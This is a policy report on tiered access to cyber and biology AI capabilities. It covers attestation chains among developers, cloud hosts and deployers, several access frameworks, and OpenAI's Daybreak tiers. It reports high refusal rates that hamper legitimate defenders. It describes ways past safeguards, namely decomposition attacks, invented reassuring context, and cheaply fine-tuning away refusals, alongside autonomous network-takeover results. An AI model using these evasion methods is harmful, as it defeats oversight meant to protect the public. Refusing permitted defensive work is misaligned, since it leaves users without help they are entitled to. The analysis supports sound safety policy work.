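# Tiered access to dangerous AI capabilities and reliance on upstream attestations

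## Who controls access to dangerous AI capabilities

Under tiered access, the supplier of an AI system offers its most dangerous capabilities only to approved users, and gives more capability or fewer restrictions to those who pass stronger checks. Developers use it mainly for capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, where knowledge that protects people can also be used to harm them. A model's developer rarely decides alone who gets access. Cloud companies host the model, businesses buy access to it, and administrators in those businesses enable it for particular employees. Each party relies on statements from the others that it cannot fully check.

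### One request, from the developer to the employee

Suppose a security software company employs a small team to attack its own products before criminals do. The team uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, but the model keeps refusing the team's requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were encountering high refusal rates across the leading models.

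OpenAI offers a variant, GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it trained to refuse less. It compared this model with GPT-5.6 Sol on requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits (pieces of code that turn a software flaw into unauthorised control). GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). GPT-5.6 Cyber complied with one prompt that GPT-5.6 Sol refused, which asked for a program that gets past the security prompts of a Mac's password store and decrypts the cookies in the Chrome browser. A tester could use such a program to show what data is exposed, and an intruder could use it to steal that data.

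The company keeps its code on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and wants to use the model there. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced that the restricted models in OpenAI's Daybreak programme would be available through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service customers use to call AI models. The company must still apply to OpenAI first. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the company fills in a form, and Persona, an identity-verification firm, writes to the contact on the form to verify the business. OpenAI then checks the company's eligibility and suitability and decides which models it may use. OpenAI tells applicants that it may ask about their security capabilities and the defensive work they plan to do.

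Once approved, the company goes to its AWS account team, because AWS requires enrolment with OpenAI for access, according to AWS's *Daybreak Red*. The company's administrators then use AWS's ordinary permission settings to decide which employees may call the model.

OpenAI knows how it trained and tested the model, what the company wrote on the form, and what the checks found. On this route, it does not see what the researcher types. If AWS retains any prompts or outputs, it stores them itself and does not share them with the model's developer, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. OpenAI therefore cannot use the company's prompts to test its judgement that the company was fit to use the model.

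AWS is better placed, though less so than its ownership of the machines might suggest. According to AWS (2026), its operators cannot read prompts and outputs while the model is running. Automatic classifiers flag suspicious traffic to OpenAI's models, and AWS keeps the flagged traffic for up to 30 days and examines it with software. Eligible customers can ask for zero data retention. The terms differ by model. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. AWS's *Data retention* explains that some developers require human review as a condition of access. AWS can question a customer and suspend its access, but it relies on OpenAI's assessment of the model's properties and of the customer's fitness to use it.

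The company knows its staff, their assignments, and which systems it owns or has permission to test. Most of what it knows about the model comes from OpenAI. The completion rates come from an internal OpenAI evaluation. On launch day OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 Cyber had reached the "High" level of cyber capability in its risk framework but not the "Critical" one. It promised to publish the system card later, so a customer that signed up that week had only a summary instead of the full document reporting the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

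Only the researcher knows the purpose of a request to reproduce a vulnerability, which "looks identical regardless of intent", in AWS's words. This is a problem with legitimate users as well as criminals. Suppose the researcher's company also tests other firms' networks for a fee. OpenAI's approval covers internal work and excludes "externally offered security services", so a researcher who uses the model on a client's server goes beyond what was approved. The client may have consented, and the prompt may not show whose server it is. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for such work, and TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that its members may use the models to run products and services they offer to clients. The clients' staff then become users too, although OpenAI has never met them.

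### The parties and what they tell one another

A capability is *dual-use* when it can be used both to protect and to harm, as exploit-writing can. *Safeguards* are measures that limit misuse of a model: trained refusals, classifiers that block requests, monitoring, and account controls. A *gatekeeper* is anyone who decides whether a person or organisation gets a restricted capability. OpenAI, AWS and the company's administrator are all gatekeepers, though only OpenAI would probably describe itself that way.

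*Upstream* means closer to the model's developer, and *downstream* means closer to the final user. AWS is an *intermediary*, a party that passes on access to a model it did not build. Resellers and contractors can also be intermediaries. The software company is a *deployer*, an organisation that builds a model into a product or service or uses it in its own operations. If it joined the partner programme and sold the model's abilities on to clients, it would be both a deployer and an intermediary.

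Claims about the model and its safeguards pass down this chain, including what the model can do, what it refuses, how it performed in tests, and whether the classifiers are on. Claims about users and their purposes pass up the chain, such as that the company exists and does security work, that a particular employee belongs to the team, and that the team has permission to attack a particular server. Some of these claims are attestations, which are statements that an identifiable party makes so that someone else can act on them. OpenAI lists "legal attestations" among the controls on its cyber models.

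Claims that developers pass down about their models and claims passed up about users go wrong for different reasons. The developer has by far the best evidence about its model, but it also has a product to sell. Its claims can also become outdated, because it can change the model or the safeguards after a customer has read about them. Claims about users start with the party that wants access, and the evidence for them is in contracts and staff records that no upstream party routinely sees. These claims may also seem better supported than they are once another company has accepted them. When AWS admits a company because OpenAI has approved it, AWS's acceptance adds no new evidence about what the company intends to do. If the company gave false answers on the original form and OpenAI missed them, AWS repeats the error.

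### From staged release to structured access

This gatekeeping is possible only if somebody keeps control of the model. In 2019 OpenAI was unsure how far to restrict GPT-2, an early text generator. Jack Clark, then its policy director, said that a more mature version of the technology could be used for disinformation or propaganda. The company chose a "staged release", publishing successive versions of the model and sharing it with selected partners to give people time to study each step. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, treats this as the precedent for the restrictions of 2026. But staged release only postpones publication, and once the last version is out, anyone can download it.

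Shevlane (2022) named a different approach in *Structured Access*. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, on a server instead of releasing them, and lets people use the model on terms the developer sets. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which approved users reached through a web page or a programming interface.

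He begins by observing that a model is both information and a tool. A developer can share the information by publishing the files, or lend the tool and limit what users can do with it. He argues that attempts to make a model safe by publishing only part of the information tend to fail, because no amount of knowledge lets a user do only the beneficial things. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the final piece of code, which produces the text. A user then had either no working chatbot or, after finding substitute code online, the complete chatbot.

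Letting people use a model while restricting what they do with it requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. The developer can build them into the software or into its procedures. For instance, a developer that does not want its model to give medical diagnoses could vet applicants and reject those who want it for that purpose. Controls on modification and reproduction protect the use controls, since a user with a copy of the weights can retrain the model to remove the restrictions. Shevlane accepts that a developer could build locks into software that runs on the user's own hardware, but he thinks the cloud is far better suited. There the developer can require users to log in, monitor what they do, block those who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that proves unsafe. It can do none of this reliably when the model runs on the user's computer.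 Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, add that publishing a model leaves decision-makers with less insight into who is using it and how, so initial openness can lead to less knowledge of the risks.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by suspending access for every customer. Nobody could have recalled a downloadable model in this way. The episode also showed that a government can force the withdrawal of a hosted model, and that customers who had done nothing wrong could lose access overnight. RUSI objects less to tiers themselves than to who sets them, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for people who are denied access. Kembery and colleagues add that too much caution leaves useful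 applications unbuilt, concentrates power over the technology in few hands, and makes safety research come too late. Shevlane responds to the worry about concentrated power by suggesting that companies could pass decisions about access to other bodies, or that governments could regulate those decisions.

In Shevlane's 2022 account, the developer mostly runs the interface itself, so it can both choose its users and monitor them. In the software company's case, OpenAI chooses the users and AWS holds whatever records exist, which weakens one of the main arguments for hosting unless the two companies share what they learn. Models with public weights have also come much closer to the best hosted models on cyber benchmarks since 2022, according to RUSI, though hosted models keep an advantage in the hardest exploitation work. Restricting access to a hosted model therefore probably delays the spread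 of dangerous capabilities, but it is uncertain for how long.

### How dangerous the capabilities are

Whether gaining time is worthwhile depends on what a malicious user could do with the model. For cyber attacks, the most direct evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. By May, a newer checkpoint (a later state of the same model) had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How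 fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI concluded that capability can jump without a new release, which is a problem for anyone downstream who relies on a description of the earlier version.

The network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, partly addressed that question. It described a harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. According to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra compromised this network in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, on which OpenAI built the variant that the software company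 wanted, failed every time.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits of these tests: the network again had no human defenders, the testers had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to what the public can do with them. It is still a fair guide to the capabilities a gatekeeper controls, because approved users are asking for some of those safeguards to be removed.

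The evidence in biology does not clearly point in the same direction, and may point the other way. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised laboratory trial with 153 participants and AI models from mid-2025. They found no significant uplift, or gain from the model's help, on the trial's main outcome. A trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used. But it tested how much models help people, whereas AISI's cyber ranges tested only what a model does by itself. A cyber attack can take place entirely in software, whereas work with organisms requires materials and practical skill, so a strong result in one field is weak evidence about the other.

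There is at least one report of real-world misuse in cyber. According to Anthropic, whose account RUSI cites, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. This evidence seems to support some control over the strongest cyber models, while the case for control in biology rests more on how bad the worst outcome would be than on any measured effect. In both fields, defenders and researchers have legitimate reasons to seek the same capabilities as attackers, and their prompts can look the same. A gatekeeper that admitted only the users it had verified itself would refuse nearly everyone, so it has to decide when it may rely on another party's attestation.

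## How access tiers are designed

A developer that restricts a model must still decide what approved users will get, and that decision affects how much the developer needs to know about them. Five settings define an access tier: the capability offered, the safeguards that stay in place, the form of access, the eligible users, and the conditions those users must keep meeting. Users usually get access either through a hosted interface, where the developer or a cloud company runs the model, or by receiving the weights, which they run on their own machines. The continuing conditions can forbid users to pass access to others, require that prompts be stored for inspection, and let the gatekeeper cut a user off.

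Changing one setting creates a different tier, even if the model keeps its name. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives two examples from biology. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, through a hosted interface, but lets only academic and other non-commercial users download the weights. EvolutionaryScale varied the capability by offering its biological model ESM3 through a hosted interface and publishing a smaller version for academic research. In the software company's case, the safeguards differed, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Cyber to refuse less than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also forbids using the model for clients, and lifting this continuing condition would create another tier with the same model and staff. The US order of June 2026 aimed to change only who was eligible, by excluding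 foreign nationals from two otherwise unchanged models.

Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, call each way of making part of a model available an "access style", and the full set of styles a developer offers to different groups an "access regime". They argue that a model's risk depends on the style and the group together. Someone who can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on new examples, may be able to remove its refusals, whereas someone with a chat window can only look for a prompt that gets past them. They complained in 2024 that many developers' safety frameworks did not address how a model's risk category changes with the style of access.

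The settings can also compensate for one another. A gatekeeper that knows little about a user can offer a weaker model, leave more safeguards on, or keep the model on its own servers.

### Hosting in exchange for lighter checks

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. It sorts AI tools trained on biological data to make predictions or designs into four risk levels. The framework lists misuse scenarios for eight kinds of tool, and a developer sets a tool's level by judging how far someone could use it to carry out those scenarios. Three features can then raise the level: new experimental data in the training or validation, designs unlike anything documented in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms.

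The examples show how these considerations combine. A model that scores whether a protein will bind to other molecules is at level 1. A large general model of protein or genome sequences is at level 2 if nobody has validated its output in a laboratory. Level 3 includes a much narrower tool, which redesigns one virus used in gene therapy so that it evades existing immunity. Level 4 includes a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on how their variants behave.

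The framework then crosses the risk level with the form of access:

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through a hosted interface |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

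Each step down the table adds one requirement, and the requirements for hosted use lag one level behind those for the full model. If the checks are numbered 0 (none), 1 (identity and legitimacy), 2 (a reason as well), and 3 (a specific project), a tool at level *r* requires check *r* − 1 for the full model and check *r* − 2 for hosted use, with a minimum of 0. Hosted use of a level 4 tool therefore requires the same check as providing the full version of a level 3 tool.

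The lighter check relies on the host's ability to watch and block users after admitting them, which Shevlane saw as an advantage of hosting. For a biological tool, the host can count queries and screen requests for designs related to dangerous pathogens. The gatekeeper can admit users it knows less about because it can learn from what they do and revoke access if admitting them was a mistake.

Hosting justifies lighter user checks only if someone monitors use. Carter and Butchello make the lighter checks conditional on "appropriate oversight", and they acknowledge that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped. A host has a weaker case for lighter checks if it keeps no records or withholds them from whoever approved the user. Carter and Butchello also give no measurement showing that hosting offsets one level of risk rather than half a level or two. The reduction looks most doubtful at level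 2, where it removes the user check entirely. If a host blocks an anonymous user for suspicious requests, the same person may return the next day under another name.

Developers can also release a model in parts. The code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge a new method. Code and training data together let a competent user rebuild the model, unless the computing costs too much, so a developer can sometimes control a model by controlling its data. For recipients of a full model, Carter and Butchello recommend licences that grow stricter with risk. At level 2, the recipient may pass the tool on only to other identifiable, legitimate users. At levels 3 and 4, the recipient may not pass it on. The developer could also ask for a signed licence instead of a click-through one, or let people work with the weights inside a protected system that prevents export. The protected system is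 the stronger option, because a licence cannot stop a recipient who is willing to break it.

### Choosing users for what they protect

NTI's framework is meant to establish whether a user is legitimate. In cybersecurity, a developer may have thousands of legitimate applicants and want to know which would do the most good with a head start. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, addresses this problem. It defines "differential access" as shaping access to AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers.

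It offers three approaches along a continuum. Under Promote Access, for lower-risk capabilities, the developer makes a model widely available and encourages defenders to adopt it. Under Manage Access, for medium-risk capabilities, the developer controls distribution and gives some defenders priority. Deny by Default, for the highest-risk capabilities, limits access to a select few. In its strictest form, a government or developer runs simulated attacks on defenders' systems and tells them what it found. This is a third form of access, in which defenders receive results but neither the weights nor an interface to the model.

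To choose among these approaches, a developer first measures the model's cyber skills on a scale from none to those of a well-resourced state. The model's overall score is its highest score in any area. Next the developer sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source software, and uses it to list possible users. It rates them on maturity (their ability to adopt the tool and keep it secure) and criticality (how much else depends on them). It then chooses an approach, before working out the organisational support and technical controls. The goal comes early because the best recipients depend on it. A model that excels at finding unknown flaws helps people who write software more than it helps an electricity company's incident response team.

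One illustrative scheme gives every tier the same model but different safeguards. Makers of major operating systems could use it to automate entire attacks with few restrictions. Smaller security firms and independent researchers could produce a working demonstration of an exploit, but not a detailed plan for a campaign against a stated target. Everyone else would get the ordinary safeguards.

Maturity and criticality often don't match. A water utility may be critical to a city but have almost no security staff, so a powerful model given to it could be stolen or wasted. IAPS puts such organisations among its priorities but expects them to need extra help. Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped write the 2025 report, returned to the problem in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations. *Beyond Glasswing*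 argues that companies have concentrated on managing access and neglected promoting it. A hospital, for example, needs people who can supervise a new tool and fit it into systems that cannot stop running. This is a limit of tier design, because without such people a hospital could pass every check and still be unable to use the model it is offered. The paper proposes that governments fund tools built for such places and send engineers to install them.

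### Restricting answers instead of models

Access checks for a restricted model usually cover the whole model, so someone who fails loses even its harmless uses. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes restricting particular answers and leaving the rest of a general-purpose model open. In the paper's example, a vaccine researcher might ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, but so might someone who wants a virus to escape immunity. Safety training and filters rely mainly on the text of a conversation, so a malicious user can invent a reassuring context or split a plainly harmful request into innocent-looking questions (a *decomposition attack*).

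In Wybitul's proposal, experts divide a sensitive field into categories of content and choose a credential for each. In his illustration from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to all, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require proof of identity, and information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. The system classifies each answer the model produces and checks the user's credentials. If it is confident that the answer belongs to a category for which the user lacks the credential, it refuses and names the missing credential. If it is unsure, it can log the exchange and review the answer further before releasing it.

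Wybitul calls this a strict improvement for questions the model would otherwise refuse, since legitimate users gain access and nobody loses anything. That holds only if the credentials keep out nearly everyone with bad intentions. His system would let through an insider with a genuine certificate or a thief with a stolen account, both of whom a blanket refusal would stop. He says providers can set requirements strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries, but he offers no test of this.

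Stopping decomposition attacks inconveniences users more, because it means requiring verification for questions that people can now ask freely. To find an upper limit on the inconvenience, Wybitul considers a crude system that would require verification for every query about pathogens. He estimates that it would affect 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he cites an existing set of safety filters that wrongly refuses about 0.5%.

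The estimate comes from a dataset of one million anonymised conversations on the free and Pro versions of Anthropic's Claude, grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the topics whose labels contained fragments such as "virus", "patho", "immune" or "genom", and excluded those with fragments such as "agric" that suggested a false match. This method probably counts a lot of biology unrelated to pathogens, and it misses dangerous questions whose topic labels contain none of the fragments. The sample also excludes business and research customers who use the models through an API, where biologists may make up a larger share. Even if the gate affects only a small share of all queries and most people never encounter it, virologists would encounter it throughout the working day.

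The figure doesn't show whether the gate would work, and nobody has tested the system as a whole. Wybitul considers three ways to build it. First, a provider could train separate models with different knowledge, but it might have to maintain dozens of them. The second option, which is entirely theoretical, is to confine each category of knowledge to its own small module inside one model, so that anyone who kept a module switched off to evade detection would also lose its knowledge. Third, the provider could use filters outside the model. Companies already run such filters for other purposes, but a filter less capable than the model can miss disguised content. Wybitul acknowledges that no one has validated any of the three for sorting answers into risk categories.

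### A viral-vector tool under four schemes

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a more general scheme in which regulators or a standards body would assign every AI system to one of three tiers. Tier 1, for learning, contains deliberately limited systems that anyone may use anonymously or download. Tier 2, for research and development, requires users to register, and identity checks and monitoring become stricter as capability rises. Tier 3, for the most capable systems and the most consequential work, is open only to vetted organisations, and the systems' weights are not made public.

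Four considerations each indicate a tier from 1 to 3: capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in the system's field (*D*), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (*S*). The highest result wins:

*T* = max{*T*<sub>C</sub>(*C*), *T*<sub>A</sub>(*A*), *T*<sub>D</sub>(*D*), *T*<sub>S</sub>(*S*)}

A system with modest capabilities can end up in Tier 3 because of its field alone, and a developer cannot bring a powerful one down to Tier 1 by describing it as educational.

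The gene-therapy tool in NTI's level 3 shows how much the schemes differ. Gene therapists use adeno-associated virus to carry genes into a patient's cells, and the tool designs variants that existing immunity does not block. Suppose a small, recently founded gene-therapy company applies for access.

Under Carter and Butchello's framework, the company can use the hosted version once it shows that it exists and has a legitimate interest in such tools. To download the model, it must also give a good reason, such as developing a therapy.

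Differential access was designed for cybersecurity, so applying it here requires some extrapolation. The tool would probably fall under Manage Access. The developer would then rank applicants by what they protect, placing a public health laboratory or a large vaccine manufacturer ahead of the small company. NTI's framework instead admits everyone who meets the standard for the tool's level, without ranking them.

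Wybitul's illustration would make access harder for the company. The tool's designs concern the surface of a virus, which puts them in his highest category, and a gene therapist who has never handled a dangerous pathogen may have no biosafety certificate. Sorting the tool's answers by category would also achieve little, since nearly all of them belong in the same one. His method makes more sense for a general chatbot with the same knowledge.

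Toh and Jain list biological design among their high-consequence fields, where a tool belongs in a higher tier than a general-purpose system of equal capability. A tool offered for research belongs at least in Tier 2, but the same tool belongs in Tier 3 if its developer offers it for operational use in such a field. In Tier 3, the operator is expected to keep the power to monitor, update and revoke, which effectively means hosting the model. A company that could download the model under NTI's framework could then lose that option.

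The sharpest disagreement is thus over the model weights. Toh and Jain's formal model represents access as a single number from 0 (no access) to 1 (anonymous download), which combines the number of eligible users with the form of access. NTI's table separates the two, so a developer can admit more people by keeping the weights. That design seems more useful for a specialised tool. For a general chatbot, whose users mostly ask about other things, Wybitul's approach would inconvenience fewer people, if someone can make the classification work.

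### Who sets the criteria, and who gains from them

All four schemes depend on someone's judgement about who deserves access, and applicants often cannot see how that person decides. RUSI reports that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access developers have given them. Some rules for government access are also secret. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for the government to preview certain models before anyone else, but the threshold that determines which ones is classified. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, a published law that includes the power to demand access for evaluation.

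Kembery and Reed want developers to commit in advance to conditions for granting or revoking each style of access for each group. They also ask for precise definitions of terms such as "trusted third parties", so that outsiders can tell when a company breaks its own rules. In 2026, Aspen Digital published a similar proposal for cyber models, written by four employees of the US telecoms company Comcast. They propose a public framework that sets out who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order they get access, who coordinates, and who sets and enforces the rules. None of these five points covers how a rejected applicant can appeal, which was part of RUSI's complaint.

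Publishing the criteria shows impostors what to imitate. According to the Comcast paper, the process can still be public while sensitive technical details stay private, as is established practice in reporting software flaws. This is persuasive where the criteria depend on facts that are hard to fake, but less so where a convincing website and an email address are enough to qualify.

A published rule can also be unfair. Carter and Butchello found wide concern among the experts they interviewed that measures of legitimacy favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Wybitul raises the same problem about certificates that some countries do not issue. The proposed remedies are flexible criteria, free or cheap access, and human review of unusual cases. But discretion makes decisions less predictable, and a reviewer who is allowed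 to make exceptions for unfamiliar universities could be deceived into approving a plausible fraud. A gatekeeper could reduce these problems by publishing several ways to prove the same fact and recording its reasons when it accepts other evidence.

Hosting helps with part of this, since a laboratory without powerful computers can use a hosted model it could not run itself. But some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government, and that researchers might hesitate to identify themselves for fear of funding cuts or intimidation. Many academic developers also lack the money for computing, maintenance and staff to check users.

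In cybersecurity, early access favors large technology firms partly by design, because securing a widely used operating system protects everyone who uses it. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* counts 12 major technology firms among Glasswing's launch partners and finds that federal agencies and critical infrastructure are less involved. Ee and Kraprayoon add that the first group was mostly big US firms, although many of the systems that the world's networks depend on are outside the US. RUSI warns that countries without access may turn to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can use without being vetted.

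Selective access also gives some firms an advantage over their competitors. The Comcast paper argues that if a developer uses unclear criteria to admit one company in a sector and not another, customers may move to the one with access. Comcast has an interest here, since the paper's eligibility test favours companies whose disruption would harm the public, and it lists communications networks among the systems at risk. But the concern about commercial effects doesn't rest on Comcast's argument alone. Kembery and Reed observe that a developer may prefer an access regime because it brings in paying customers, even if it also helps malicious users.

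The best defence of favouring a few large firms is that a cloud provider or security company with early access can protect thousands of customers who could not use the model themselves. This justifies giving early access to firms that fix flaws in shared software, but not keeping a competitor out after it has met the same standard. It is also a good reason to require the firms with early access to share what they learn, as the Comcast paper recommends.

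### How long a restriction matters

How long a restriction delays access to a capability depends on how far models with public weights trail the leading models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reported in May 2026 that since January the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on an index of general capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, covered only cyber capability and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap AISI measured through most of 2025 was six to ten months.

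Other measurements make it less clear that the gap in cyber is closing steadily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, was six to seven months behind closed models. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the longer figure does not show that the gap has widened again. A joint preliminary assessment by the British institute and its US counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, was significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest frontier models.

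If these lags persist, a developer that restricts a cyber model on the day it is ready gains roughly half a year before attackers can download something comparable. The downloaded model will also be easier to misuse. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open-weight model with less than $200 of computing. AISI warned that the narrower gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

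Ee and Kraprayoon accept that restricting access to a dangerous capability only delays its spread. They borrow the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between the capability's first demonstration and its general availability, and argue that the buffer's value depends on how many flaws defenders fix before it ends. Half a year may be long enough for a large software company to find and patch serious flaws in its own products, but it is short for a hospital that must test every patch before installing it.

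Each tier's conditions should include a review date. IAPS's scheme supports this, since it suggests that once open-weight models match a restricted model, a developer may do better to promote the restricted model to defenders. By then attackers can use the open-weight models, so continued vetting mostly delays honest users.

None of these figures covers biology, where a tool's own developer may undermine a restriction. Most scientific journals and many funders require researchers to make their data and tools openly available, according to Carter and Butchello, so a team that restricts its model may struggle to publish the work. Carter and Butchello ask funders to pay for hosting platforms, which could give peer reviewers the full model without releasing it to everyone.

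## Tiered access programmes in operation

In April 2026, a week apart, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered a restricted cyber model to selected users. Anthropic invited about 50 organisations whose software or services many people depend on. OpenAI took applications from anyone who defends computer systems, and gave more access to applicants who provided more evidence about themselves. Both companies have since revised their programmes several times, and by December both took applications and granted access in tiers. Most public information about either scheme comes from the company that runs it.

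### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer refusals in security work, and a limited set of organisations could use more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less, for members willing to undergo further checks.

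OpenAI argued that no company should decide centrally who may defend themselves. It wanted objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and planned to automate the decisions over time. But it first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and was still discussing access with US government agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI also warned of possible limits for customers who wanted zero data retention or used the model through another company's platform, because it would see less of how they used it.

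OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access the programme had by May. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Members with trusted access used the same model, but its classifiers blocked defensive work less often, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. They still could not use it to steal credentials, deploy malware or attack other people's systems. A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing and red teaming, which are authorised attacks meant to expose weaknesses. Members had to protect their accounts against phishing, though an organisation could instead attest that its own sign-on system did so.

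OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The top access level mainly changed which requests the model refused, so benchmark scores for the two models would have measured little of what a user gained from approval.

In August OpenAI added two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with fewer safeguards for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity. Blue removes the filters outside the model but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into it. OpenAI reports that on its internal test of advanced attack requests, Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed almost all of the requests. Judging by this test, an attacker wrongly approved for Red would get far more help than one wrongly approved for Blue. But the test does not cover milder help, such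 as finding flaws in code, which Blue makes easier and an attacker could also use.

OpenAI tightened access again for GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) rated it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level, meaning that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned a general release with strong safeguards but reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders cannot tell whether they met any common standard.

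### What Daybreak approval covers

OpenAI said in September that it would later give Blue members access to Astra for defensive work. By the end of November it had given access only to Blue users in organisations that also hold Red approval. The table summarises the rules in OpenAI's current guide to Daybreak.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
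| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also holds Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

Blue therefore makes no difference to OpenAI's newest general models. This affects independent researchers most, because individuals can apply only for Blue. Some complain that its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who run open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The complaint is only partly fair, because Blue does loosen the restrictions on GPT-6 Sol, a recent model.

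An individual applicant must be an adult on a paid plan, verify their identity, and register a physical security key. For both individuals and organisations, OpenAI says it weighs identity, risk, intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last criterion fits poorly with April's promise of objective rules, because honest applicants can differ greatly in this ability and OpenAI does not explain how much it counts. OpenAI also says that buying its services does not guarantee access.

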